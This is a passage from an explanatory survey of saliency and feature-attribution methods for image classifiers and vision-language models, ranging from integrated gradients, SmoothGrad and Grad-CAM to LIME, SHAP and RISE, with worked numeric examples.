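Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the change in score, F(1) − F(0), equals the sum of the IGᵢ. This requires a continuous score with a gradient almost everywhere, which networks built from ReLUs and pooling have.

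In practice, a program averages the gradient over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the true change in score, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the attributions do not add up to the change in score, as completeness requires, the user needs more points.

The method also revealed a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions even though they had different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues inspected the architecture and confirmed that the network could not tell those atoms apart, because it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

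### How far the axioms go

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their formula by stating axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. They distrusted experiments because a strange map can come from a faulty method, a faulty model or an unnatural test image, and they knew of no test that could tell these causes apart.

Besides implementation invariance and completeness, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" requires sensitivity, which means that if the image and the baseline differ in only one pixel and get different scores, that pixel must receive some credit. The gradient fails this requirement in the one-pixel example. The paper also requires that a pixel that never affects the score receive no credit. Finally, if a model's score is a weighted sum of two other models' scores, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs.

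The only methods that satisfy all of these requirements add up gradients along some path from baseline to image, or average over several such paths. A last axiom, symmetry, requires that two inputs receive equal credit if they play interchangeable roles in the model and have equal values in both the image and the baseline. Among methods that use a single path, only the straight line guarantees this.

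If a method can average over many paths, integrated gradients is no longer the only candidate, and Shapley values are one alternative. For a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, given 1 and 3, integrated gradients credits the whole output to the first input, while Shapley values credit half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several other sets of axioms also single out integrated gradients, but that each restricts the kind of method and the path in advance. The axioms are good grounds for rejecting methods that break them, but they do not prove that the highlighted pixels are the ones a person would need to know about.

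### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad addresses the other complaint, noise. It adds random noise to the photograph, computes a gradient map, repeats this many times and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ M(x + noiseₖ)

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 noisy copies of an image changed little. For 200 randomly chosen images, they judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients. They made these judgements by eye because they had no correct maps to compare with.

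In the one-pixel example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 takes the pixel below 1 in about 16% of the copies. The gradient is 1 in those copies and 0 in the rest, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16. This is an average rate of change near x = 2, not a share of the score. It depends heavily on the noise, since a standard deviation of 0.25 gives almost exactly 0 and a standard deviation of 2 gives 0.31.

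The value 0.16 is also the exact slope at x = 2 of the average score over all noisy copies. That average is about 0.92 there and still rising, whereas the real score is 1 and flat. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) accordingly groups SmoothGrad with methods that explain a smoother substitute for the network. LRP and DeepLIFT belong to the same group because they modify the network's structure. A smoother map may therefore accurately describe a function slightly different from the classifier in use.

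*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) reports that the amount of noise added to the image affects whether the map shows coarser or finer detail. It also reports that a variant that averages squared gradients can give contradictory explanations of the same image at different noise levels. A user could keep adjusting the noise until the map matched expectations. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, which add more noise to the map.

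Nobody has established why averaging works so well. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that it removes meaningless local fluctuations, but said that noise might affect some textures more than others. Sturmfels and colleagues suggested that a network can rely on one pixel and ignore its neighbours, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, and that adding independent noise to each pixel prevents this.

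### When the methods coincide

Although the methods have different starting points, Ancona and colleagues showed that four of them share one form. Each multiplies a pixel's value, or its distance from the baseline, by some version of a slope. In the one-pixel example the distance is 2, and the methods differ only in the slope:

| Method | Slope it uses | Value in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
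| Gradient times input | Slope at the image | 0 | 0 |
| LRP (ε-rule) | As above, with each ReLU's slope replaced by its output divided by its input | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | As above, but with the change in output divided by the change in input | ½ | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope along the path | ½ | 1 |

A ReLU's output divided by its input equals its slope, which is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive. LRP with the ε-rule is therefore the same as gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear operations are ReLUs, provided ε is negligible. In the two-pixel network above, the gradient and the input are both (1, 2), so their products are 1 and 4, the same values that LRP assigned.

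If the network also has no biases and the baseline is zero, DeepLIFT gives the same values. Integrated gradients does too, because dimming the whole image then scales every neuron by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off and the gradient stays constant along the path. With a zero baseline, the four methods can disagree on a ReLU network only because of its biases. The one-pixel network has two biases, which make its score level off.

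The methods give different results when a network uses other operations. LRP's ratio can become very large near zero input for a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that outputs one half when its input is zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the resulting maps concentrated on a few pixels. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule fails when a network multiplies two activations, as some language networks do, because its contributions no longer add up to the change in the network's output.

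Ancona and colleagues also tested the methods by setting random groups of inputs to zero and checking whether the change in score matched each group's total attribution. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients gave very similar results in networks without such multiplications, so DeepLIFT can approximate integrated gradients with less computation. On a large ImageNet network, however, all four methods, including those with good mathematical properties, were still noisy and poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.

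### The choice of baseline

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both need a baseline, and the result can depend on it as much as on the image. In the one-pixel example, a baseline of 0 gives the pixel a contribution of 1, a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives 0. All three are correct, because each measures the change in output from a different baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black image as the baseline for object recognition. A black image contains no objects, and its score is usually near zero, so the attributions add up to roughly the photograph's score. But integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the photograph and the baseline at each pixel, which is zero wherever the photograph is black. Sturmfels and colleagues showed that the black parts of a killer whale therefore receive zero attribution, even if the network relies on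 them. With a white baseline, the same happens to white pixels.

A zero may also be meaningful. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar were zero, a baseline of zero would give that fatal reading no importance.

They examined several alternatives:

- The valid image farthest from the photograph avoids giving any pixel a zero distance, but it contains a great deal of information about the photograph, so it does not represent missing information.
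- A blurred copy is a natural picture of missing detail, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.
- Random noise has no fixed colour, but some pixels will happen to match the photograph and lose their credit. Averaging over many random baselines reduces this problem.
- Expected gradients averages over baselines drawn from the training photographs. The attributions then explain how the score differs from the average score of those photographs, but the calculation needs more samples.

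Judging these options by eye is risky. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on digits with a small patch in the corner whose brightness indicated the correct label. An edge detector produced a more convincing picture of each digit than expected gradients did, but expected gradients highlighted the patch. Removing the patch confirmed that the network relied on it.

Tests that remove pixels have a related weakness, since they also have to replace the pixels with something. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the blurred baseline did especially well when they removed pixels by blurring them, and they did not name a best baseline.

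Later measurements confirm that the choice of baseline matters. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs with a test that inserts and deletes pixels, in which higher is better. The score was 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's own method changes the path from baseline to image, and its scores varied much less, from 0.314 to 0.345. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) had also changed the path, by adjusting the least important pixels first instead of brightening all of them together, and its maps had less noise outside the object.

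Another response is to choose the baseline to suit the question. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifiers of tissue slides, takes the baseline for a tumour slide from slides without tumours. Its maps show what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue, which is closer to what a pathologist would want to know than how it differs from a blank input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) likewise treats an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes the question explicit, but warns that an average of many physical states may itself never occur. Ordinary photographs often have no such obvious comparison, and *FRInGe* (2026) still describes the baseline as a recurring practical problem.

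### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use and extend all of these repairs, though gradient times input now serves mostly as a simple point of comparison. Integrated gradients has the most variants. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a new way of weighting the gradients and lists earlier variants that change the baseline or the path, or apply the method to neurons inside the network. The original version is also still used. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) applies it with a black baseline and 50 to 300 steps, alongside DeepLIFT, to show where a vision model finds a concept in an image. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies it to a model that processes images and text, but with eight steps, well below the range Sundararajan and colleagues recommended.

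Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, multiply activations together and apply softmax inside the network, so LRP needed new rules to handle them. AttnLRP, a 2024 extension, supplied those rules. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses them while a model generates its answer, to reduce statements that the image does not support. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the record of operations that software already keeps for backpropagation, so LRP no longer has to be adapted by hand to each architecture.

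SmoothGrad is often added to other methods. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses it to remove noise from maps that show how parts of a training image influenced a prediction, but notes that this noise might reflect real features of the model. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) extends the idea to weather forecasting.

DeepLIFT is still used in genomics, the field in which Shrikumar and colleagues tested it. *Position* (2026), a paper on models of DNA, lists it among the most common methods in that field, along with integrated gradients and the 2013 gradient maps. Its use in pathology is more limited. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), researchers have applied DeepLIFT to images of colon cancer, but there is no standard procedure for using it in clinical work.

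## How does Grad-CAM work, and why is it so widely used?

Grad-CAM makes a heatmap from the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer. The heatmap is blurry, but it depends strongly on the chosen class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this on a photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided backpropagation gave nearly identical pictures for the two classes, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the animal that matched the class. Much of the method's popularity comes from its practical advantages. It works on existing convolutional networks without retraining, and it needs only one run of the network and a partial backward pass.

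### The architecture that CAM requires

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed for networks that end in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer, such a network averages each feature map over all its positions, a step called global average pooling. A single linear layer then computes the class score from these averages:

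S = Σₖ wₖ · (average of Aₖ)

where Aₖ is feature map k and wₖ is its weight for the class. The network would get the same score if it first combined the feature maps into one grid,

M = Σₖ wₖAₖ

and then averaged that grid. M is the class activation map. Its values show exactly how much each position in the last layer contributed to the score. A program enlarges M to the size of the photograph and lays it on top.

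AlexNet and VGG, a deeper network from Oxford, end in several fully connected layers. To apply CAM, Zhou and colleagues replaced these with an extra convolutional layer, global average pooling and one linear layer, then retrained the networks on 1.3 million photographs. VGG's top prediction was then wrong 33.4% of the time, up from 31.2%, and AlexNet's was wrong 51.1% of the time, up from 42.6%. Adding two more convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%. CAM therefore explains a modified network, which is usually slightly less accurate than the original.

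In return, the maps located objects better than gradient maps did. Each method had five guesses per photograph, and a guess counted only if both its label and its box were correct. The modified VGG had an error of 45.1%, compared with 51.5% for gradient maps from the original VGG, even though the original network was better at labelling. Averaging each feature map also worked better than keeping only its largest value. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that one distinctive part of an object is enough to produce a high maximum, but a high average requires the network to respond to the whole object.

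### Replacing the weights with gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need for a special architecture by taking the weights from gradients. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and choose a class score S.
2. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient of S with respect to every value in the last convolutional layer's feature maps.
3. Average the gradient over each feature map to get its weight, αₖ.
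4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Set negative values to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

As a formula, before the enlargement:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

where Z is the number of positions in a feature map. In a network built for CAM, the gradient is wₖ/Z at every position, so αₖ is the CAM weight divided by a constant. The two methods then produce the same map, except that Grad-CAM removes the negative values.

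On the unmodified VGG-16, Grad-CAM located objects about as well as CAM did on the retrained version. Its error was slightly lower with one guess (56.5% against 57.2%) and slightly higher with five (46.4% against 45.1%). Selvaraju and colleagues used the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to object parts and its output preserves their locations. Maps from earlier layers located objects less accurately.

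S can be any output with a gradient, such as a caption or the answer to a question. When a model had to name the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted the red lower part and the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap.

### What the last step removes

Suppose the last layer has only two feature maps, each with two rows and two columns, and the averaged gradients are 0.5 for A₁ and −1 for A₂:

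| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 · A₁ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 · A₂ | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| After the ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The finished map has one bright corner. It would look the same if the second filter had not responded at all, even though that filter's response across the whole bottom row is evidence against the class. In a network built for CAM, this evidence would outweigh the evidence in favour and make the score negative.

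Reversing the signs of the weights changes the sum to −2, 0, 2 and 2, so the ReLU leaves only the bottom row, which was hidden before. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, because removing the contents of the highlighted region should raise the class score.

Grad-CAM uses a ReLU to show only evidence in favour of the class and to help locate objects. In one test, removing the ReLU raised the localisation error from 59.7% to 75.0%. This is a good reason to use it for finding objects, but a full account of the class score would need the negative values too.

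Programs usually also rescale the map so that its highest value is 1, which hides how strong the evidence was. Selvaraju and colleagues made changes too small for a person to see in the photograph of the cat and dog, so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with more than 99.99% probability. Grad-CAM's map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, even though the network now gave that class almost no probability. They took this as a sign that the method is robust. It also means that a map for a very improbable class can look as convincing as a map for the class the network predicts.

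### What the average hides

Averaging the gradient loses no information in a network built for CAM, but in other networks the gradient can vary across a feature map. The weight of 0.5 for A₁ could be the average of gradients of −1 in the top left corner and 1 in the other three. A₁ is active only in the top left, where a higher value would lower the class score, but Grad-CAM would still show this corner as evidence for the class.

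*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) identified this problem and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies the gradient and the feature map position by position before adding up the maps. This method is gradient times input, applied to feature maps instead of pixels. In the example, it gives the top left corner −1 × 4 = −4. If a network has only one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, the HiResCAM values plus a constant add up exactly to the class score. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so the guarantee does not cover it.

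Draelos and Carin found that, on everyday photographs, Grad-CAM's highlighted areas were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's. In one case, Grad-CAM suggested that a network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, but HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture had contributed. The averaging may therefore produce some of the smoothness that makes Grad-CAM's maps easy to read.

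### What a coarse map leaves out

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions, so each value in the Grad-CAM map covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Enlarging the map to the size of the image blends neighbouring values, which hides the grid but adds no detail.

The grid matters most for small targets. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) compared everyday photographs with brain scans in which the tumours covered a few percent of the image. Combining the last layer with finer, earlier layers made the brightest point fall on the target more often, by 21 percentage points for the smallest targets and 1 point for the largest.

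Even a sharp heatmap shows only which region mattered, not which property of it. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. It was only 82% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of men and women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which would fit a network that relied on gender, but also one that relied on age or skin colour. Two other findings suggested that it relied on gender. The network mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, and in the search results 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%.

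Finer-CAM, reviewed in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), explains why one class scores higher than a similar one. For two species of bird, this could shift the highlight from the whole bird to its beak, but it would still not show whether the beak's colour or shape mattered.

Selvaraju and colleagues add detail with Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the picture from guided backpropagation. For "tiger cat", the result shows stripes on the cat and leaves out the dog. But the stripes come from guided backpropagation, so if Nie and Zhang are right about that method, the stripes could appear whether or not the network used them. Draelos and Carin note that Guided Grad-CAM fails a test that plain Grad-CAM passes, because it still produces convincing pictures after researchers scramble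 a network's weights.

### What the human studies measured

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with paid online workers, and both tested Guided Grad-CAM instead of the plain heatmap.

The first study used photographs with exactly two kinds of labelled object. For each of 90 pairs of photograph and object, the researchers made a visualization with each of four methods. The 43 workers saw only these visualizations and chose which of the two objects each one showed. Each visualization received nine ratings.

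| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| Deconvnet | 53.33% |
| Deconvnet combined with Grad-CAM | 60.37% |

Grad-CAM made both kinds of picture more specific to a class. But guessing would be right about half the time, so even the best pictures often failed to show which object they were meant to explain.

In the second study, 54 workers compared pictures from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 for photographs that both networks had labelled correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so most of the preference for VGG-16 was present without Grad-CAM.

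Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that their pictures can help people trust the better network. But the study compared only one pair of networks, so the ratings could also reflect how clear each network's pictures looked. It also did not test whether workers could tell when a network was wrong.

The researchers checked faithfulness separately by covering patches of 2,510 photographs and measuring how the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the map was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better than the older method, but its maps agreed only weakly with the effect of covering patches, since a perfect match would give 1.

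### Other ways to weight the feature maps

Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers that introduce, refine or analyse methods in this family. Most of these methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps but compute the weights differently.

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) replaces the plain average of the gradient with a weighted average, using second and third derivatives to set the weight of each position. The weighting is meant to keep parts of an object, or one of several similar objects, from fading out of the map. But *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that ignoring negative gradients has the same effect. Some software labelled "Grad-CAM" does this, so two studies that report using Grad-CAM may have used different formulas.

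Other methods avoid gradients by measuring what happens when the network runs on altered values. Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and uses the fraction of the class score that disappears as the weight, as *Cluster-CAM* (2023) explains:

αₖ = (S − Sₖ)/S

where Sₖ is the score without feature map k. *Score-CAM* (2019) instead enlarges each feature map and uses it as a mask, so that only the parts of the photograph where the filter responded remain visible. The score of the masked photograph, compared with that of a baseline image, becomes the weight. Because both methods measure the effect of a large change, they can give weight to a feature map whose gradient is zero because of saturation.

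Methods that don't use gradients are slower because they need a separate run of the network for every feature map, and the networks that Zhou and colleagues modified have 1,024 feature maps in the last layer. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found Score-CAM about eight times slower than gradient-based methods. According to *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025), Score-CAM is still the most commonly used method without gradients.

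Eigen-CAM (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) displays the first principal component of the feature maps, which is their main pattern of variation, without using gradients or class scores. This can locate a prominent object even when the classifier mislabels it, but cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

### How widely researchers use it

An undated online listing gives 20,561 citations for the 2017 version of the Grad-CAM paper by Selvaraju and colleagues. The figure includes work that criticises or modifies Grad-CAM, so it is a better measure of the method's influence than of its everyday use.

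Researchers still use Grad-CAM to check what a classifier relies on. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) built a small network that recognises 38 hand signs on a phone. They used Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ to see whether the network relied on the hand or the background. A plausible map is not evidence that the network used the highlighted pixels, so they also tested the maps by removing and restoring those pixels and by scrambling the network's weights. *VR-FuseNet* (2025) uses Grad-CAM++ in a system that detects eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina.

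### Maps for vision transformers

Both CAM and Grad-CAM assume that each position in the last layer corresponds roughly to the same position in the photograph. Convolution makes this plausible, because each filter covers only a small neighbourhood of the layer below. A vision transformer instead cuts the photograph into square patches, often in a 14 by 14 grid, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, so a patch's token in the last layer can contain information from anywhere in the photograph. The classifier usually computes its prediction from an additional "class token", which has no position in the image.

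The weights in these mixtures, called attention weights, resemble a saliency map but describe only one layer at a time. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, combines them across layers. If the class token takes 60% of its mixture from one token, which took 50% of its own mixture from a patch, that route adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the patch's score. Rollout sums the contributions from all routes to each patch. It doesn't use a class score, so it gives the same map for every class.

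Chefer and colleagues made the maps specific to a class in 2021 by also using the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) used rollout and a method based on Chefer's to compare two bird classifiers, one that had first learned to write captions and one trained only on labels. The captioning model was no more accurate, but its maps put more weight on parts such as beaks and wings and less on the background. With both methods, covering the highlighted patches also reduced its confidence more than the other model's.

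Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, returned to CAM's approach of changing the architecture. In their network, patches do not exchange information through self-attention, although the network averages blocks of neighbouring patches as it goes deeper. The class token adds up contributions from the patches. Applying the final linear layer to each contribution gives a map whose values add up to the class score. As with CAM, this approach loses some accuracy and requires training a special network.

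### Maps for models that write text

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a single map per image is no longer enough. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes a map for each token in the answer by adding up what each image patch contributes directly to that token's score through the attention layers. The model already computes most of the necessary values while it writes, so the method needs no extra run or backward pass.

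They tested several methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, in two ways: removing the highlighted pixels, and showing only those pixels on a blank canvas. The table gives the model's confidence in its original caption, on a scale where a blank image scores 0 and the full image scores 100. A good map should score low on the first test and high on the second.

| Method | Top 30% of pixels removed | Only top 30% shown |
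|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 78.3 | 28.0 |
| Attention rollout | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| AttnLRP | 52.9 | 45.7 |
| Gong and colleagues | 50.3 | 45.2 |

Grad-CAM did worst of the four on both tests, so its success with convolutional networks does not carry over to this model. AttnLRP, the version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, did about as well as the new method.

Gong and colleagues then used their maps to train models, giving a model a higher reward when more of its map fell inside a box that people had drawn around the relevant part of the image. This improved its performance on the tasks they tested, and they describe its reasoning as more faithful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, however, agreement with a human's box shows plausibility rather than faithfulness. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that their maps may be less faithful than slower methods because they leave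 out indirect contributions. A model could therefore learn to produce maps that match the boxes while still using other parts of the image indirectly.

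## What can be learned by removing parts of an image?

A gradient describes the effect of small changes to an image. To see the effect of a large change, such as removing a dog's face, researchers can cover the face and run the classifier again. They use such removals both to make saliency maps and to test maps made by other methods. Something has to replace the missing pixels, and the choice of replacement can determine the result.

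### Sliding a grey square across the photograph

Zeiler and Fergus studied the classifier's answer by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position, a method now known as occlusion. They had used the same square to check their pictures of filters. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the most active filter in the fifth layer responded to the lettering, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

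Occlusion takes a separate run of the network for each position of the square. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used occlusion for comparison, moving a square of 64 by 64 pixels in steps of eight pixels. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs.

Occlusion fails when an image contains the same evidence twice. Suppose the score is the larger of two pixel values,

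score = max(x₁, x₂)

and both pixels equal 1. Blacking out either one leaves the score at 1, so occlusion credits neither, although blacking out both takes the score to 0. A photograph of two dogs could behave in the same way. The only way to discover that these pixels matter is to remove them together, and later methods do this in several ways.

### LIME fits a simple model to many damaged copies

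Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class.
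4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which superpixels are visible.

The weights of the linear model form the map. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z and g(z) is the linear model's prediction. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, so lightly damaged copies count most. Ribeiro and colleagues also limited the number of superpixels in the explanation, to ten in their example with photographs.

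The two-pixel example has four possible copies. If all four count equally, LIME gives each pixel a weight of 0.5. If σ is small, the copy without either pixel hardly counts, and the other three all score 1, so both weights approach zero, as in occlusion. The credit each pixel gets therefore depends on σ, which the user chooses.

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any kind of model. For text, it removes words instead of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. In one post, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

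LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Inception, a Google image classifier. It also alters copies of the image at random, so a second run can give a different map, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this uncertainty. LIME cannot explain some behaviour however many copies it makes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of superpixels can explain.

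### Shapley values average over every order

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation all approximate a model's output by a sum with one number per input. They proved that only one such sum has three properties:

- The numbers add up to the model's output, after allowing for a constant.
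- An input that is missing gets zero.
- If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its number does not fall.

The numbers with these properties are the Shapley values:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here M is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs other than i. The formula gives the average change in the output when input i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs. In the two-pixel example, whichever pixel is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second leaves it unchanged. Each pixel is first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5.

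Lundberg and Lee compared their approach, SHAP, with people's judgements. In one story, three men earned a dollar for each question that the best of them answered correctly. They got five, four and none right, so together they earned $5. Shapley values give them $3, $2 and $0. Occlusion would credit the first man with $1 and the others with nothing, because without him the group would still have earned $4. The answers of 52 online participants agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

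The participants knew the rule, so the study shows that people find this way of sharing credit natural, not that Shapley values predict what happens when an input is removed. In another of Lundberg and Lee's examples, a sickness score is 2 for a patient with both fever and cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, the average of +5 when it is added first and −3 when it is added second. But removing either symptom raises that patient's score by 3.

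An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of inputs, and 50 superpixels have more than a quadrillion (10¹⁵) combinations. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression but gives the most weight to copies with almost everything or almost nothing visible. They used 50,000 samples for images of handwritten digits.

SHAP also requires a choice of what replaces a missing pixel. In principle, it averages the model's output over the values the hidden pixels could have, given the visible ones. Because this average is hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee usually treat the pixels as independent, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated.

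### Learning the smallest mask that changes the answer

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse. Their mask m has a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep) for each pixel, and the search minimises

λ · Σ (1 − mᵢ) + S(image altered by m)

The first term penalises the amount deleted, and the second is the score after deletion. The search can also look for the smallest region that is enough to preserve the score. In the two-pixel example with a small λ, the deletion mask removes both pixels, while the preservation mask keeps only one, and it doesn't matter which.

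The search takes 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. It can find a pattern that fools the network instead of one that hides the evidence. For a photograph of a cup, the mask contained swirls along the rim. In another photograph, it added sharp shapes to the sky instead of deleting the pole that the classifier had recognised. Fong and Vedaldi discouraged this by penalising abrupt changes in the mask, enlarging it from a coarse grid and shifting it randomly by a few pixels. They also preferred to delete by blurring, because replacing pixels with a constant colour or noise creates such patterns more easily.

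The mask is an edit to the image, so anyone can check its effect. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Blurring each one by hand confirmed that hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar. The training photographs for this class appeared to contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, a competing method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

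The result depends on λ, which sets the penalty for each deleted pixel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a successor, extremal perturbations, that avoids this dependence by fixing the mask's area in advance and searching for the most effective mask of that size.

### Averaging thousands of random masks

Petsiuk and colleagues' method, RISE, needs neither gradients nor superpixels. It fills a grid of 7 by 7 cells at random with zeros and ones, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. Multiplying the photograph by this mask darkens some regions and leaves others visible. After many masks, the value of a pixel is approximately the average score of the masked images in which it was visible:

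value of pixel i = (1 / (N·p)) · Σₙ S(image × maskₙ) · maskₙ(i)

where N is the number of masks and p is the average mask value, here one half. Coarse masks are necessary because switching pixels on and off independently would create too many possible masks, and tiny patterns can change a classifier's answer.

RISE can explain a network's mistakes. One network predicted a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. RISE's maps can be noisy, especially when the objects in a photograph differ in size.

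The table compares the methods on the two-pixel example, with a third pixel added that does not affect the score. The compute figures were reported for particular experiments, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Model runs per image | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 441 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME | 1,000 to 5,000 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
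| Learned deletion mask | 300 forward and 300 backward | deleted | deleted | kept |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

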